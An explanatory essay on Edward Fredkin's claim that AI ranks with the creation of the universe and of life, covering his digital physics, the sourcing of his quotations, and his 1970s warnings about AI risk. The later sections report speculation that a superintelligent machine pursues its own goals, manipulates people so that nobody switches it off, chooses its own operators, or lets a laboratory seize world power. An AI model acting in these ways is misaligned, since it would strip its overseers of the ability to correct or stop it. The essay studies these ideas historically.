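# Edward Fredkin's claim that artificial intelligence ranks with the creation of the universe and the appearance of life

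## Who Edward Fredkin was and why he grouped the universe, life and AI

Edward Fredkin (1934–2023) was an American computer scientist who held that the appearance of artificial intelligence ranks in importance with the creation of the universe and the appearance of life. The claim appeared in print in 1979 in *Machines Who Think*, Pamela McCorduck's history of AI, and Fredkin repeated it on film for the BBC in 1982. His unusual theory of physics, in which the universe is itself a computation, partly explains why he ranked his own field with the creation of the universe.

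### From fighter pilot to MIT professor

Fredkin dropped out of Caltech in his second year, joined the US Air Force and trained as a fighter pilot. In 1956 the Air Force sent him to MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to help test SAGE, a computerised air-defence system. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software entrepreneur who knew Fredkin for forty years and wrote a memoir of him, estimates that only a few hundred people in the world were programmers at the time. The journalist Robert Wright (1988) reports in *Did the Universe Just Happen?*, a profile for *The Atlantic*, that the Air Force enrolled Fredkin in computer-science courses at the laboratory and that he taught himself physics over the following years.

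His next job was at Bolt Beranek and Newman, a consulting firm near Boston, where he worked with Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, two of the founders of AI. He then started a company whose machines read photographic film into computers. The company went public in January 1969 and made him rich enough to buy a Caribbean island. MIT had meanwhile hired him as a visiting professor, and it soon made him a full professor although he had no degree. From 1971 to 1974 he directed Project MAC, the forerunner of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, though Wolfram doubts that he was ever central to the laboratory's intellectual work. He later offered a $100,000 prize for the first computer to beat a world chess champion, which the IBM team behind Deep Blue won in 1997. So he knew AI up close, as a manager and patron, and he worried about where it would lead.

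His best-known invention is the Fredkin gate, a building block for reversible logic. An ordinary AND gate turns two bits into one, and an output of 0 could have come from any of three inputs, so the gate destroys information. A reversible gate gives each input a different output, so anyone can work out the input from the output. The Fredkin gate takes three bits and swaps the second and third if the first is 1. Passing the result through the gate again restores the original bits. The gate can still do ordinary logic. If the third input is 0, the third output is the AND of the other two inputs.

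This work addressed the heat that computers give off. In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM had established that erasing information is the only part of computing that must give off heat, and almost everyone assumed that a general-purpose computer had to erase information. Fredkin and, by a different route, Charles Bennett of IBM showed that it did not. Fredkin also took the result as support for his physics. He reasoned that because the motion of atoms and molecules could in theory run backwards, a computer underlying them should erase no information. Wright points out that this does not strictly follow, since an ordinary computer can simulate reversible motion in a roundabout way. Fredkin answered that such an arrangement would be "aesthetically obnoxious", which is more a preference than an argument.

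### Digital physics

Fredkin taught a course at MIT in the 1970s called "Digital Physics", and the name stuck. He shares credit for the idea with the German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse, who published first, in 1967. Brian Hayes, in *Computational Creationism*, attributes the conjecture to Zuse and says Fredkin pursued it more vigorously. Fredkin later arranged for an English translation of Zuse's book.

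In *A New Cosmogony*, Fredkin (1992) bases the theory on a single assumption, which he calls Finite Nature. It holds that every physical quantity, including space and time, comes in smallest units, so a small region can hold only a limited amount of information. He defends it mostly with history. Matter turned out to consist of atoms, electric charge came in electrons and light in photons, and no experiment has verified that anything is continuous.

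Given that assumption, space is a lattice of cells. He guessed that they might be around the Planck length, 1.6 × 10⁻³³ cm, in size. Each cell is in one of a few states, which can be taken to be 0 and 1. At each tick, the same rule sets every cell's next state from the present states of the cells near it. Mathematicians call a system like this a cellular automaton. In Fredkin's view, physics is how the running of this rule looks to creatures inside the system. An electron is a pattern of bits, and it moves when that pattern reappears a little further along while the bits stay where they are.

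A toy version fits on a few lines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cellular Automata* starts with a single row of cells, each either on or off, and a row is enough here too. The rule can be the first interesting one that Wright credits to Fredkin: a cell comes on if an odd number of the cells in its neighbourhood were on a moment ago, and otherwise goes off. Fredkin's version used a flat grid, with a neighbourhood made up of the cell and its four nearest neighbours. In a row, the neighbourhood is the cell and the one on either side. Start with one cell on:

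```
tick 0    . . . . 1 . . . .
tick 1    . . . 1 1 1 . . .
tick 2    . . 1 . 1 . 1 . .
tick 3    . 1 1 . 1 . 1 1 .
tick 4    1 . . . 1 . . . 1
```

At tick 0, the middle cell and its two neighbours each have exactly one lit cell in their group of three. One is odd, so all three are on at tick 1. The middle cell then has three lit cells in its group and stays on, the cells beside it have two and go off, and the cells just outside these three have one and come on. At tick 2, the row therefore holds three separate copies of the original lit cell. Any starting pattern up to four cells wide also becomes three copies after four ticks.

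The rule has no instruction to copy, yet it produces copies just by counting to three. This understandably excited people, because replication is a good part of what distinguishes living things. The comparison with life is limited, though, because this rule copies every pattern indiscriminately and nothing in the row competes or evolves.

Sources disagree about when Fredkin first ran such rules. Wright puts it in the late 1950s. Wolfram once accepted a date of 1961 and printed it in a book, but changed his mind after going through Fredkin's papers. Fredkin was still working out by pure thought what simple rules would do in a 25-page document from 1969, and the odd-number rule first appears in a student's report of June 1970. The documents look like better evidence than the recollections. They also confirm that by 1969, a decade before the claim about the three events appeared in print, Fredkin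 was writing about the universe as a simulation on a giant computer.

### Three questions and three events

Over lunch on his island, Fredkin told Wright that there are three great philosophical questions: what life is, what consciousness, thinking and memory are, and how the universe works. He thought his "informational viewpoint" covered all three. In his view, an information process runs physics at the lowest level. At a much higher level, DNA holds a digital description of a creature, and another process turns that description into the creature. Thought is information processing at a further level. He added that his viewpoint was one more way of modelling reality and wasn't the best way to see everything.

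The three questions line up fairly well with the three events. The creation of the universe started the first process, the appearance of life started the second, and AI starts the third on new hardware. Someone who thinks this way could easily see the Big Bang, the first cell and the first thinking machine as events of the same kind. This is an interpretation, as Fredkin does not mention the three events in Wright's profile or list them in *A New Cosmogony*.

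The third event also matches its question only loosely, because the question is about thinking, and there was thinking on Earth long before there were computers. A strict parallel would make the third event the first brain, or perhaps the first human being. Fredkin's later writing suggests why he might have passed over both. In 1992 he described human brains as very close in design and capability to those of chimpanzees and gorillas, and as shaped by evolution for survival in jungles and forests. He then imagined a computer with 6 × 10²³ elements, made from a block of silicon as heavy as a jet airliner, and reckoned that it could out-think all the people who have ever lived put together. If the human mind is a small step up from the ape's and the machine mind is a leap on that scale, then the machine is the natural choice for the third event. This is a reasonable guess at his reasons, but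 still a guess, because he wrote the 1992 passage more than ten years after making the claim.

Fredkin connected intelligence with the creation of the universe. If physics is a running computation, he reasoned, the computer must be somewhere outside our universe, just as a computer is not part of the program it runs. Fredkin called this outside place "Other". Something there sets the initial conditions and starts the computer, which then computes our world. The creation of the universe, the first event on his list, may therefore have been a piece of computer engineering itself. To explain why anyone would run such a program, he relied on a result he traced to Alan Turing's work in the 1930s. In general there is no shortcut to a program's outcome, so the only way to learn how a universe turns out is to run it. He told Wright that he had no religious belief, but that the universe was probably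 the consequence of "something I would call intelligent".

As part of the same cosmology, Fredkin estimated that a ball of Planck-sized cells no bigger than a large star could re-run the large-scale history of the universe in 100 seconds. The actual universe has about 10⁶³ times that capacity. He inferred that everything we know of, including ourselves, may be incidental to the universe's purpose. If so, it is hard to see why anyone but us would rank life on one planet, or the machines it builds, with the creation of the universe.

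*Edward Fredkin*, an entry in the online philosophy reference Information Philosopher, takes a different view of information. It argues that for billions of years physical forces simply pushed particles around, and that nothing processed information until living things appeared. On that view, life and AI would still belong together, but the creation of the universe would not belong with them.

### How physicists and philosophers received the theory

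Very few physicists accepted digital physics. Fredkin acknowledged this in 1992, writing that nearly every scientist in the world thought the evidence insufficient to decide for Finite Nature. Minsky and the physicist Richard Feynman both admired him, but Wright found that neither believed the universe was a computer. According to Wolfram, the MIT physicist Philip Morrison told students that of course a computer person thinks the universe is a computer, and that a cheese merchant would think it was a big cheese. His criticism applies at least as well to Fredkin's claim about the three events, which ranks a development in his own field with the creation of the universe and the appearance of life.

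Wolfram, who also thinks that the universe is computational, has a more specific objection. He repeatedly told Fredkin that twentieth-century physics rules out a fixed grid of cells as the lowest level of the universe. Fredkin's odd-number rule on a flat grid shows one reason. At each tick, a cell influences only its four neighbours, so after many ticks its influence can reach a diamond-shaped region that extends further along the rows and columns than along the diagonals, whereas light spreads equally in every direction. Defenders reply that a lattice's directional differences can disappear at large scales, as they do in some solids, but nobody has shown that space works like that. Quantum mechanics poses a further problem, because Fredkin's automaton is deterministic and each cell responds only to its surroundings, and experiments have excluded most theories of that type.

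Wolfram prefers a structure in which space has no fixed grid and changes as the computation runs. He is a rival of Fredkin's, and he admits he worried that people would dismiss his work because they confused it with Fredkin's. But the problem with a fixed grid doesn't depend on Wolfram's alternative being right.

A columnist in the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's became convinced that all the really interesting ideas in *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram's 2002 book, were Fredkin's. The columnist added that Fredkin knew his view seemed to contradict both quantum physics and relativity, and was trying to resolve the conflict. Wolfram had earlier written a letter supporting Fredkin's move to the physics department at Boston University. He wrote that if Fredkin was right, the discovery might compare in importance with that of quantisation, but warned that it might not be true. Reversible logic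 has lasted longer than the argument because quantum computers need it, and the Fredkin gate became famous along with them.

The philosopher Andrii Synytsia (2026), in *Epistemological Aspects of Edward Fredkin's Digital Cosmology*, concludes that progress in AI has done little to make the theory more believable. Many of Fredkin's assumptions remain unconfirmed, and reducing everything to computation leaves consciousness and human experience unexplained. The first point seems right, because a machine that reasons is evidence that reasoning can be a computation but provides no evidence about electrons. If digital physics was Fredkin's reason for grouping the three events, his case is weak for the universe and much stronger for AI.

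Synytsia is less convincing when he attributes to Fredkin the view that AI must be completely predictable because it follows algorithms. Fredkin's argument about shortcuts suggests otherwise, because even when a program is fully determined, running it may be the only way to find out its result.

### Pamela McCorduck

The writer Pamela McCorduck was the first to put Fredkin's claim into a book. She interviewed the founders of AI in the 1970s, while most of them were still in mid-career, and saw their field as the latest form of an old human wish to make minds. She still held that view in *An Epochal Scientific, Technological, And Social—"Human"—Event* (McCorduck, 2015), where she wrote that people have imagined and yearned for an intelligence beyond the human for as long as there are records, and that some very deep drive must be behind it. She thought this drive was self-preservation, and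 that people were turning to their own enhanced minds because the gods they prayed to had failed to protect them. She also mentioned, as the opinion of "more mystical" people, the idea that humanity is a mere step in the evolution of intelligence in the universe. Fredkin's own view was close to this, and McCorduck was already thinking about AI on the scale of all human history when she interviewed him.

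## What Fredkin said in 1979 and in 1982

The two versions of Fredkin's claim differ slightly. *Turing’s Prophecy*, by the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001), quotes the 1979 version at some length. The 1982 version is in the BBC's *Scientist, Edward Fredkin on historic significance of AI; 1982* (1982), a 54-second clip that Getty Images sells with a transcript.

| | 1979 version, as Kurzweil quotes it | 1982 version, in the BBC clip |
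|---|---|---|
| The list | "three events of equal importance" | "three great events in a sort of history" |
| The universe | "a fairly important event" | "obviously the biggest and most important event" |
| Life | "a kind of organizing principle" | an "almost magical organising principle" and "another major event" |
| AI | third on the list, with no comment | "equal in importance" and "a kind-of life that's very different" |

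### The source of the 1979 wording

Kurzweil opened a speech with the passage on 25 June 1995 and published the text on his website in August 2001. He introduced Fredkin as a fellow student of computer science from MIT, then turned to the growth of computing power. He did not name McCorduck or her book, and the published speech has no source notes. The 1979 wording in the table therefore comes from a later quotation, not directly from *Machines Who Think*, and the date depends on the usual attribution to that book.

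The attribution is easy to believe because SNAC's *McCorduck, Pamela* (2016), an entry in an online database of archives, lists Fredkin among the thirty-six scientists McCorduck interviewed for *Machines Who Think*. Judging by the chapter summaries in the book's table of contents, the passage could be in either of two chapters. Chapter 8, "Us and Them", starts on page 167 and includes some speculation about why AI provokes people to extremes. The final chapter, "Forging the Gods", starts on page 329, ends before the bibliography on page 359, and speculates about the future. The final chapter seems likelier for a claim on this scale, but the summaries aren't detailed enough to confirm it.

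Kurzweil's quotation has six ellipses, two of them within the list itself. One comes straight after "three events of equal importance", where a speaker would explain or soften the word "equal". The other comes just before AI. The quotation ends once Fredkin has named AI, so if he went on to say why it belonged there, Kurzweil left that out. The exact punctuation is weak evidence, though, because the web page has careless errors. For example, it gives 1929 as the completion date of an imaginary brain-scanning project that the speech places in the 2020s.

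### The intellectual steam hammer

Fredkin leads up to the three events by comparing people with machines. He says humans are okay and he is glad to be one, but they are "only human". It doesn't make him feel bad that machines dig better ditches than people do, or that a crane lifts more than anyone can. He then mentions John Henry, the railway worker of American folklore who hammered holes in rock for explosives, and who beat a steam-powered machine in a race but died of the effort. Fredkin says "we're up against the intellectual steam hammer". He says intellectuals feel threatened but needn't, because the idea that humans have to be the best in the universe is far-fetched, and they certainly aren't the best physically.

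The three events come in the next sentence, and Kurzweil marks no omission between the two sentences. So Fredkin offers the ranking at least partly as consolation. His reasoning seems to be that humans have already accepted without much distress that machines are stronger, and that thinking is one more ability in which a machine can overtake them. Human supremacy hardly matters in his list, since none of the three events is the appearance of human beings. Someone who sees history that way has less to lose when a machine turns out to be cleverer.

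This comparison works fairly well as comfort for wounded pride, since few people feel diminished by a crane. It works less well for anyone whose living depends on being good at something, and John Henry is an odd example, because the contest kills him. Fredkin grants that there were people whose whole life was physical, but in the quoted text he doesn't say what became of them. Many people who lost physical work to machines could move to work that needed more thought, but it is not obvious where people who think for a living would move next. A crane also lifts only what its operator wants lifted, while a machine that out-thinks its owner may not do what its owner wants. Fredkin knew this, since he was giving warnings about AI in the same period.

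Fredkin says in an aside that someone who didn't understand enough might argue that life shouldn't or couldn't happen "on thermodynamic grounds". The argument would be that the total disorder of an isolated system does not fall, according to the second law of thermodynamics, yet a living cell is extremely orderly and builds more order as it grows and divides. This objection fails because the Earth is not isolated. Sunlight comes in, heat goes out into space, and the disorder that leaves with the heat far exceeds the order that living things create. Fredkin evidently knew this. His point is presumably that life looks impossible until one understands it, which is a decent reason for calling its appearance a great event. Kurzweil's excerpt contains no similar reason for calling the appearance of AI a great event.

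### The date of the Horizon film

The year 1982 is probably wrong. The clip's catalogue entry gives its date as 21 March 1982, and the file name includes "horizon", "bettermind" and "210382". But the BBC science series *Horizon* aired on Mondays in those years, and 21 March 1982 was a Sunday. The series had a programme about Japan on 15 March 1982 and one about private medicine on 22 March, and neither title resembles "bettermind". On Monday 21 March 1983, the same day and month as in the catalogue, the BBC broadcast a *Horizon* called "Better Mind the Computer", which fits the file name. The simplest explanation is that someone typed the wrong year.

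The catalogue describes Fredkin as speaking in 1982. That could happen to be right, since the BBC may well have filmed him some months before the broadcast, but the catalogue gives no separate filming date. The entry's keywords include "raw footage", so viewers in 1983 may not have seen the whole 54 seconds. The best citation for this version is therefore *Horizon*, "Better Mind the Computer", 21 March 1983, with a note that the archive lists it under 1982. "The 1982 version" is still a convenient name for it.

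The BBC film is better evidence than the quotation because it records Fredkin himself speaking, and its transcript has no ellipses and keeps his hesitations. Before he gets to the universe, he talks about "some kind of perspective" in "some sort of universal terms", and about what the first event "might be like". He sounds like someone trying out a way of looking at things, so it would be a mistake to treat each word as part of a definition.

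### Equal to what?

In the 1979 version, Fredkin begins by saying that the creation of the universe, the appearance of life and the appearance of AI are equally important. He is presumably joking when he calls the creation of the universe "fairly important".

The 1982 version is less clear. Fredkin first says that the creation of the universe is obviously the biggest and most important event. He then calls life another major event, and finally describes AI as equal in importance, without saying what it is equal to. Taken literally, he must mean equal to life, because he has already put the universe above everything else. On that reading, AI ranks below the creation of the universe, and the claim is weaker than the one from 1979.

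Fredkin may also have meant this more loosely. People often say that several things are equally important when they mean that all of them belong in the top class, and he was speaking off the cuff. If so, he hadn't changed his mind but had only put his view less carefully. The wording alone isn't enough to settle which reading is right, but it gives some support to the literal one. "Obviously" is a strong word in a speech otherwise full of "sort of" and "kind of", and Fredkin made a point of separating the universe from the other two.

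The later version also gives a reason for the ranking: Fredkin says AI is a very different kind of life, with possibilities for intellectual achievement that humans find hard to imagine. This makes the comparison with life much more natural. If AI is a new kind of life, its arrival would be something like a second origin of life, and someone could rank it level with the first. But the third event on the list would then be a special case of the second. The 1979 version, at least in Kurzweil's excerpt, treats life and AI as separate.

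Neither version makes clear when AI appears. Fredkin uses the word "appearance" for both life and AI, as if both had already happened. Yet the reason he gives in 1982 is all about possibilities, which suggests an event still under way or still to come. McCorduck, who is supposed to have first printed his claim, had a definite moment in mind. Her memoir *This Could Be Important* (2019) describes the Christmas holidays of 1955, when Allen Newell and Herbert Simon worked out how a program could prove theorems in logic. In January, Simon told his students that he and Newell had invented a thinking machine. McCorduck compares the moment to a single-celled creature becoming multicellular, or to the first hominid standing up on her hind legs. These are very big events, but they are steps within the history of life, so she claims much less for AI's first success than Fredkin claimed for AI.

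### The popular quotation

The phrase people usually repeat, "three great events", comes from the film. The 1979 version, as Kurzweil gives it, is "three events of equal importance", without the word "great". *Machines Who Think* is therefore very probably the wrong source to cite for "three great events", although Fredkin did say it.

The position of the word "equal" helps identify which version a quotation follows. In 1979 it describes all three events before the list begins, while in the 1982 film it is attached to AI at the end. Quoting "three great events" and "equal in importance" from the film without the remark that the universe is obviously the biggest turns the 1982 version back into the stronger claim of 1979.

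The mix-up is understandable, because the book is a standard history of AI and a respectable source, while the film clip is in a commercial footage library under the wrong year. It affects the date as well as the credit. Dating "three great events" to 1979 places it three or four years too early.

### How far to trust McCorduck's quotations

The 1979 version is probably older than its publication date. SNAC dates McCorduck's interviews to 1974 and 1975. If the passage comes from her interview with Fredkin, he most likely said it then, around the time he stopped directing Project MAC. That was four or five years before the book came out and perhaps eight years before the BBC showed its film. McCorduck remembers starting her interviews around Cambridge, Massachusetts, in March 1975, with Marvin Minsky among the first, but a transcript of an interview with Minsky is dated 12 October 1974. Either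 she had seen him before the series began or she misremembered the date. She was still visiting Minsky to talk about AI in February 1977, so a later conversation with Fredkin is also possible.

McCorduck's methods were good for a writer with no training as a historian. She taped the interviews, raised money to have them transcribed, and deposited them at Carnegie Mellon University, where researchers can consult them. A quotation made this way deserves more trust than one from memory, but a tape can't confirm an interviewee's account of what someone else said. Edward Feigenbaum, who had been in the classroom when Simon made his remark about inventing a thinking machine, told McCorduck about it nearly twenty years later, and she printed his account word for word. When she repeated it to Simon, he laughed and asked, "Did I say that?" Fredkin's claim doesn't have this weakness, because he was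 speaking for himself.

The stronger complaint against *Machines Who Think* is that McCorduck tended to pass over testimony that didn't suit her theme of an ancient wish to make minds. J. C. Shaw, who wrote the theorem-proving program with Newell and Simon, told her on 16 June 1975 that he had seen AI as a way past the limits of operations research, the mathematical study of how organisations should make decisions. Simon often gave similar practical reasons. Yet the book mentions operations research only a couple of times, in passing. Historians who went back to the transcripts have found material for a different account, with more about military and business problems and less about the dream of artificial minds.

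Fredkin's ranking of AI with the creation of the universe suited McCorduck's book, which was about an ancient dream coming true, so she had good reason to print it. She was also unlikely to argue with him, because she recalls that she couldn't judge the scientific importance of the work and that "I easily gave them the benefit of the doubt". The passage is therefore good evidence of what Fredkin thought, but poor evidence of what AI researchers in general thought in the 1970s, since Shaw, at least, was thinking on a much smaller scale.

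Fredkin paid for McCorduck's book through his private foundation. Several funders had turned her down before he came forward as an anonymous donor at MIT, and she learned who he was only after publication. She writes that she could not have written the book without this help. According to SNAC, however, the National Endowment for the Humanities funded the interviews. McCorduck remembers the Endowment rejecting her almost at once. Her version is more convincing because she was the one asking for the money and she describes the refusal in some detail, though the Endowment may have funded part of the work later.

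Fredkin's funding was probably less of a problem than it looks. McCorduck didn't know her patron's name, so she couldn't have been rewarding him, although she did know that he was at MIT, where she interviewed only a handful of people. Any favouritism in the book is more likely to be towards Carnegie Mellon, where her husband led the computer science department and where Newell and Simon were her friends as well as her subjects.

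The film is the best check on the printed words. In it, years after the interviews, Fredkin listed the same three events in the same order and again called life an organising principle, which is an unusual phrase. McCorduck and Kurzweil are therefore very unlikely to have invented or badly distorted the claim. The film is not fully independent confirmation, because by then Fredkin had presumably read the book he had paid for.

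## Fredkin's warnings about AI and the writers who revived them

Fredkin told intellectuals not to feel threatened by machines, but in the same book he warned that AI might slip out of human control and complained that almost nobody in his field would talk about it. McCorduck quotes him at length. The words can safely be attributed to Fredkin because the speaker refers to McCarthy and to Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT professor who had become the field's best-known critic from within, as other people, and McCorduck quotes Minsky separately in the same chapter. Fredkin had held such views for a long time. Wolfram found that Fredkin's 1963 article on timesharing, or sharing one computer among many users, ends with a vision of AI taking over from humans.

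### What he was afraid of

Fredkin expected hardware to stop being an obstacle to building AI. He said a five-dollar machine was already better than one that had cost five million dollars twenty years earlier, a millionfold fall in price, or roughly a halving every year. He predicted that a paper boy would soon be able to save up for a good enough computer in a month, and that a gifted loner could then build AI in private using other people's research. He thought licensing computers had never been practical, and that only a measure as extreme as a sudden, worldwide death penalty for using electricity might prevent such private work.

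Fredkin expected that once machines started getting smart, they would get very smart very fast. AI would do in "a matter of hours" what had taken humans and their society tens of thousands of years. He imagined two machines, Sam and George, talking to each other. Someone knocks on Sam to ask what they are talking about, and before the question is finished, Sam has said more to George than all the people who ever lived said in their lives. Sam can only answer, "Things in general". The story raises a serious worry that people can't supervise a conversation they can't follow.

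Fredkin also thought that some machines would eventually have goals of their own, whatever people did. He said there might be a way to postpone or even avoid this, but that it is very hard to keep something a million times smarter than you as a slave. Pulling the plug wouldn't help, in his view, because a machine that smart could make sure nobody wanted to, for instance by providing cures for a few diseases.

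Fredkin's most unusual fear was about who would have the first such machine. He said that if the breakthrough came at Stanford, the danger was that the Stanford AI Lab, rather than the United States, might take over the world.

### The argument, step by step

Fredkin was talking to an interviewer and never set this out formally, but his remarks fit together as an argument:

1. Computers powerful enough for AI will become so cheap that no government can stop people from building it.
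2. Once machines begin to get smart, they will leave human society far behind within hours.
3. A machine that far ahead can pursue its own goals and can prevent people from switching it off.
4. The first group to build one may gain immense power before anyone else can react.
5. So people must prepare before AI is obviously coming, and abandoning the research would only leave the first machine to someone else.

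The claims about goals and about power conflict. If nobody can keep the machine as a slave, the Stanford AI Lab can't either, and the power belongs to the machine. Fredkin could answer that the machine might obey its builders for a while, or that these are two separate disasters and either is bad enough, but he doesn't choose between these answers.

The warnings depend almost entirely on how fast machines improve. If they took ten years to go from fairly clever to far beyond us, people could wait for clear signs and still have time to act. Rivals could also catch up, especially if hardware were as cheap as Fredkin predicted. A lead of a few weeks would give a laboratory immense power only if everyone else fell too far behind in that time to catch up.

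### What Good had already said

The British mathematician I. J. Good had published a better account of why progress might suddenly speed up. In 1965 he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Fredkin predicts similar runaway progress but doesn't explain what would cause it.

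Several of Fredkin's other points were also in print before 1979. Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, collected early examples in a timeline, *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012). In 1970 Good explained that switching off the power might fail because the machine could recommend its own operators, choose older men who didn't mind losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. In 1966 a writer named Cade argued that whichever nation let a superior machine govern it would quickly dominate the world, and that this would end in a single supreme authority.

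Others had seen before Fredkin that AI could concentrate power, but he was unusual in imagining that a laboratory would hold that power. Cade assumed that building such a machine would take a major national effort, so a government would at least know about it. A university laboratory or a loner could build one without any government noticing, and the usual checks on states, such as treaties and rival armies, would be of little use.

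Fredkin also added a report of how his colleagues reacted. Good had hoped in 1970 that people would have thoroughly discussed the implications and safeguards by 1980, and he wanted someone to start an association to do this. Fredkin's complaint, printed in 1979, is evidence that the discussion wasn't going well.

### Why colleagues kept quiet

Fredkin said he couldn't persuade anyone else in the field to worry as he did. Some colleagues got annoyed. Some told him he was right, but that it would be "a great disservice to the world" to mention it. Others advised him to wait until it was more obvious that AI was on its way, but he thought that by then it would be too late. He named nobody, so it is hard to know how many people said these things or how seriously they meant them.

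There is good independent evidence that researchers were putting the subject off. *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) reconstructs a meeting on Lake Como in June 1972, where ten men from AI research and related fields discussed the social implications of their work. These included loss of control over systems too complex to understand, tools for political megalomaniacs, and cut-throat international competition. The men then signed a joint conclusion that machine intelligence needed more time to develop, and made no commitments. McCarthy, who was there, maintained that it was "too early to speculate".

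Powell calls this disingenuous, since the group had been speculating happily. She blames threats to research funding and the researchers' confidence that AI would help solve the problems it caused. McCarthy had written for the meeting that AI would let people understand the consequences of different policies much better. Fredkin knew this view and answered that asking an AI what to do presumes that the good guys have it first.

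Still, Fredkin exaggerated his isolation. Donald Michie, the Edinburgh researcher who organised the Como meeting, tried to hold another in 1974, 1975 and 1976 but never found enough money and participants. Minsky told McCorduck that some people should be worrying about whether AI would turn out to be a huge disaster or "one of the best events in the universe". Minsky later warned, in a 1983 afterword to Vernor Vinge's science-fiction story *True Names*, that a slight, careless design error could lead powerful machines to put their goals ahead of ours. Muehlhauser quotes the passage in *Minsky on AI risk in the 80s and 90s*.

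Many researchers may also have kept quiet because they thought the danger was remote. In a survey of past forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because the field's early optimism had failed so visibly. Good had guessed in 1962 that the explosion would come in 1978. When Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists in 1972, 42% expected machines with adult human intelligence to take more than fifty years. Unless Fredkin was right about the speed, it was fairly reasonable for these people to tell him to wait.

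### Fredkin's remedy

Fredkin did not want to stop the research. He thought Weizenbaum was asking for the impossible, "bringing time to a halt", and that the Russians would carry on anyway. He said the only reasonable course was to develop AI for everyone's benefit, not just that of "some singular mad genius". He also thought society would need AI for protection, because only another AI could discover that a mad scientist was building one in the mountains of Ecuador.

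Fredkin's plan is thin because he told McCorduck what the work should aim at, but not who should run it, pay for it or decide what was best for society. The point about Ecuador also gives every country and laboratory a reason to hurry, since each can say it needs the machine for defence.

Fredkin took some practical steps against other dangers. He bought his island in 1970 partly as a refuge, assuming that fallout from a nuclear war wouldn't reach it, though current models suggest it would. He also had what Wolfram calls an "algorithmic plan" for preventing a third world war. With AI, his money mostly went towards progress. Besides the chess prize, he funded one for automated theorem proving, which the American Mathematical Society administered. It paid out a few milestone awards, but its grand prize, for a substantial theorem in which a computer played a major role, was still unclaimed when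 his foundation's assets dwindled and the offer lapsed. The prizes rewarded what machines could do and did nothing to make them safer, but they are consistent with his belief that AI was coming anyway and had better come in the open.

Michie tried something closer to a political remedy. Powell recounts that Michie called for collaboration between East and West at a workshop in Leningrad in 1977. Michie also wrote to a colleague about the importance of working together on neutral soil. Fredkin, by contrast, mentioned the Russians mainly as a reason why nobody could stop.

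Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have since rejected the idea of building AI through an international coalition. In *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that people know far too little about making such a machine safe for it to matter who is in charge. They want to shut down research on superintelligence and suggest investing in human intelligence instead. Their objection is a serious problem for Fredkin's remedy because he had already granted most of it. If a machine a million times smarter than its owners won't stay their slave, public-spirited owners have the same problem as a mad genius. Fredkin could reply that a shutdown is still impossible, since he thought hardware would be too cheap to control. Evidence about chips and computing costs could help settle that point.

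### How the warnings came back

By 2012 even people who studied the history of AI risk had lost track of Fredkin. Muehlhauser's 2012 timeline goes straight from a 1977 novel about an intelligent computer worm to a 1982 paper by Good, omitting both Fredkin's warnings and his claim about the three events.

A commenter revived the warnings in July 2013, in an internet forum thread for remarks not worth their own post. The commenter got the quotations from Miles Brundage, later a policy researcher at OpenAI, and reprinted them under short headings on speed of thought, whether advanced AIs would share our goals, AI built in a basement, bad guys developing AI first, and Fredkin's attempts to raise the alarm. None of the Fredkin passages includes his claim about the three events.

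Muehlhauser also wrote a blog post about Fredkin, *Fredkin on AI risk in 1979*. His piece on Minsky, which he presented as a follow-up, is entirely about risk and doesn't mention the three events. Other short histories leave out both the warnings and the ranking. *History of AI Risk Thought*, an online summary by pedrochaves and other contributors based on Muehlhauser's 2012 series, goes from Good to Minsky without mentioning Fredkin. The overview of 1950 to 2000 in *Timeline of AI safety* also omits him, and its examples are Good, Vinge and the computer scientist Bill Joy.

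The writers who revived Fredkin's warnings were looking for early arguments about danger, and his ranking isn't one, which is probably why the ranking and the warnings have been cited separately. Readers who know only the ranking could take him for a simple enthusiast. The warnings alone could leave them unaware that he thought intellectuals had no reason to feel threatened.

### The warnings in 2026

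AI has not yet advanced nearly as fast as Fredkin predicted. Fitting ten thousand years into one day would require a speed-up of more than 3.5 million times. His prediction is hard to refute, because he could say that the hours he described haven't started yet. But machines have been getting visibly smarter for years without such a jump, which has left time for the public argument he thought would come too late.

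Fredkin has also been wrong so far about the paper boy. The strongest systems come from a few very large companies, and none of them has taken over the world. His fear of a single laboratory looks more reasonable than his fear of a lone genius, since one of those companies is more likely than a paper boy to take over first.

The silence has largely ended. By January 2015 nearly 200 public intellectuals had written short essays for the website Edge on machines that think, as Bensinger (2015) noted in *What to think about machines that think*. Laboratory leaders now discuss the danger in public. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (May 2023), a one-sentence declaration that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Judging by Fredkin's account, few of his colleagues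 in the 1970s would have signed it.

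## Kurzweil's use of the claim and the case for and against the ranking

Kurzweil repeated Fredkin's ranking rather than the warnings that writers on AI risk repeated. His 1995 talk opens with Fredkin's three events but never returns to the first two. The rest of the talk is about how fast computers improve and what they will be able to do.

### The chessboard

Kurzweil relies on Moore's law, which he states as a doubling every 18 months in the computing power a given sum buys. He explains the effect with the legend of the inventor of chess, who asks an emperor for one grain of rice on the first square of the board and twice as many on each square after that. After 32 squares the emperor has given about 4 billion grains, which he can supply. The whole board would require 18 million trillion grains, and growing them would take fields with twice the area of the Earth. Kurzweil counted about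 32 doublings between the relay computers of the early 1940s and 1995, so he told his audience that they had just finished the first half of the board.

Kurzweil tells much of the rest as a history written in 2030. An ordinary personal computer matches the raw computing power of a human brain in 2020, and machines reach human intelligence by 2030. In 2040, on the last square, a personal computer can simulate 10,000 brains, each running 10,000 times faster than a real one. That is a hundred-million-fold gain in twenty years, whereas doubling every 18 months gives only about ten-thousand-fold. He seems to reach the larger figure by having circuit density and circuit speed each double every 18 months, which quadruples total power.

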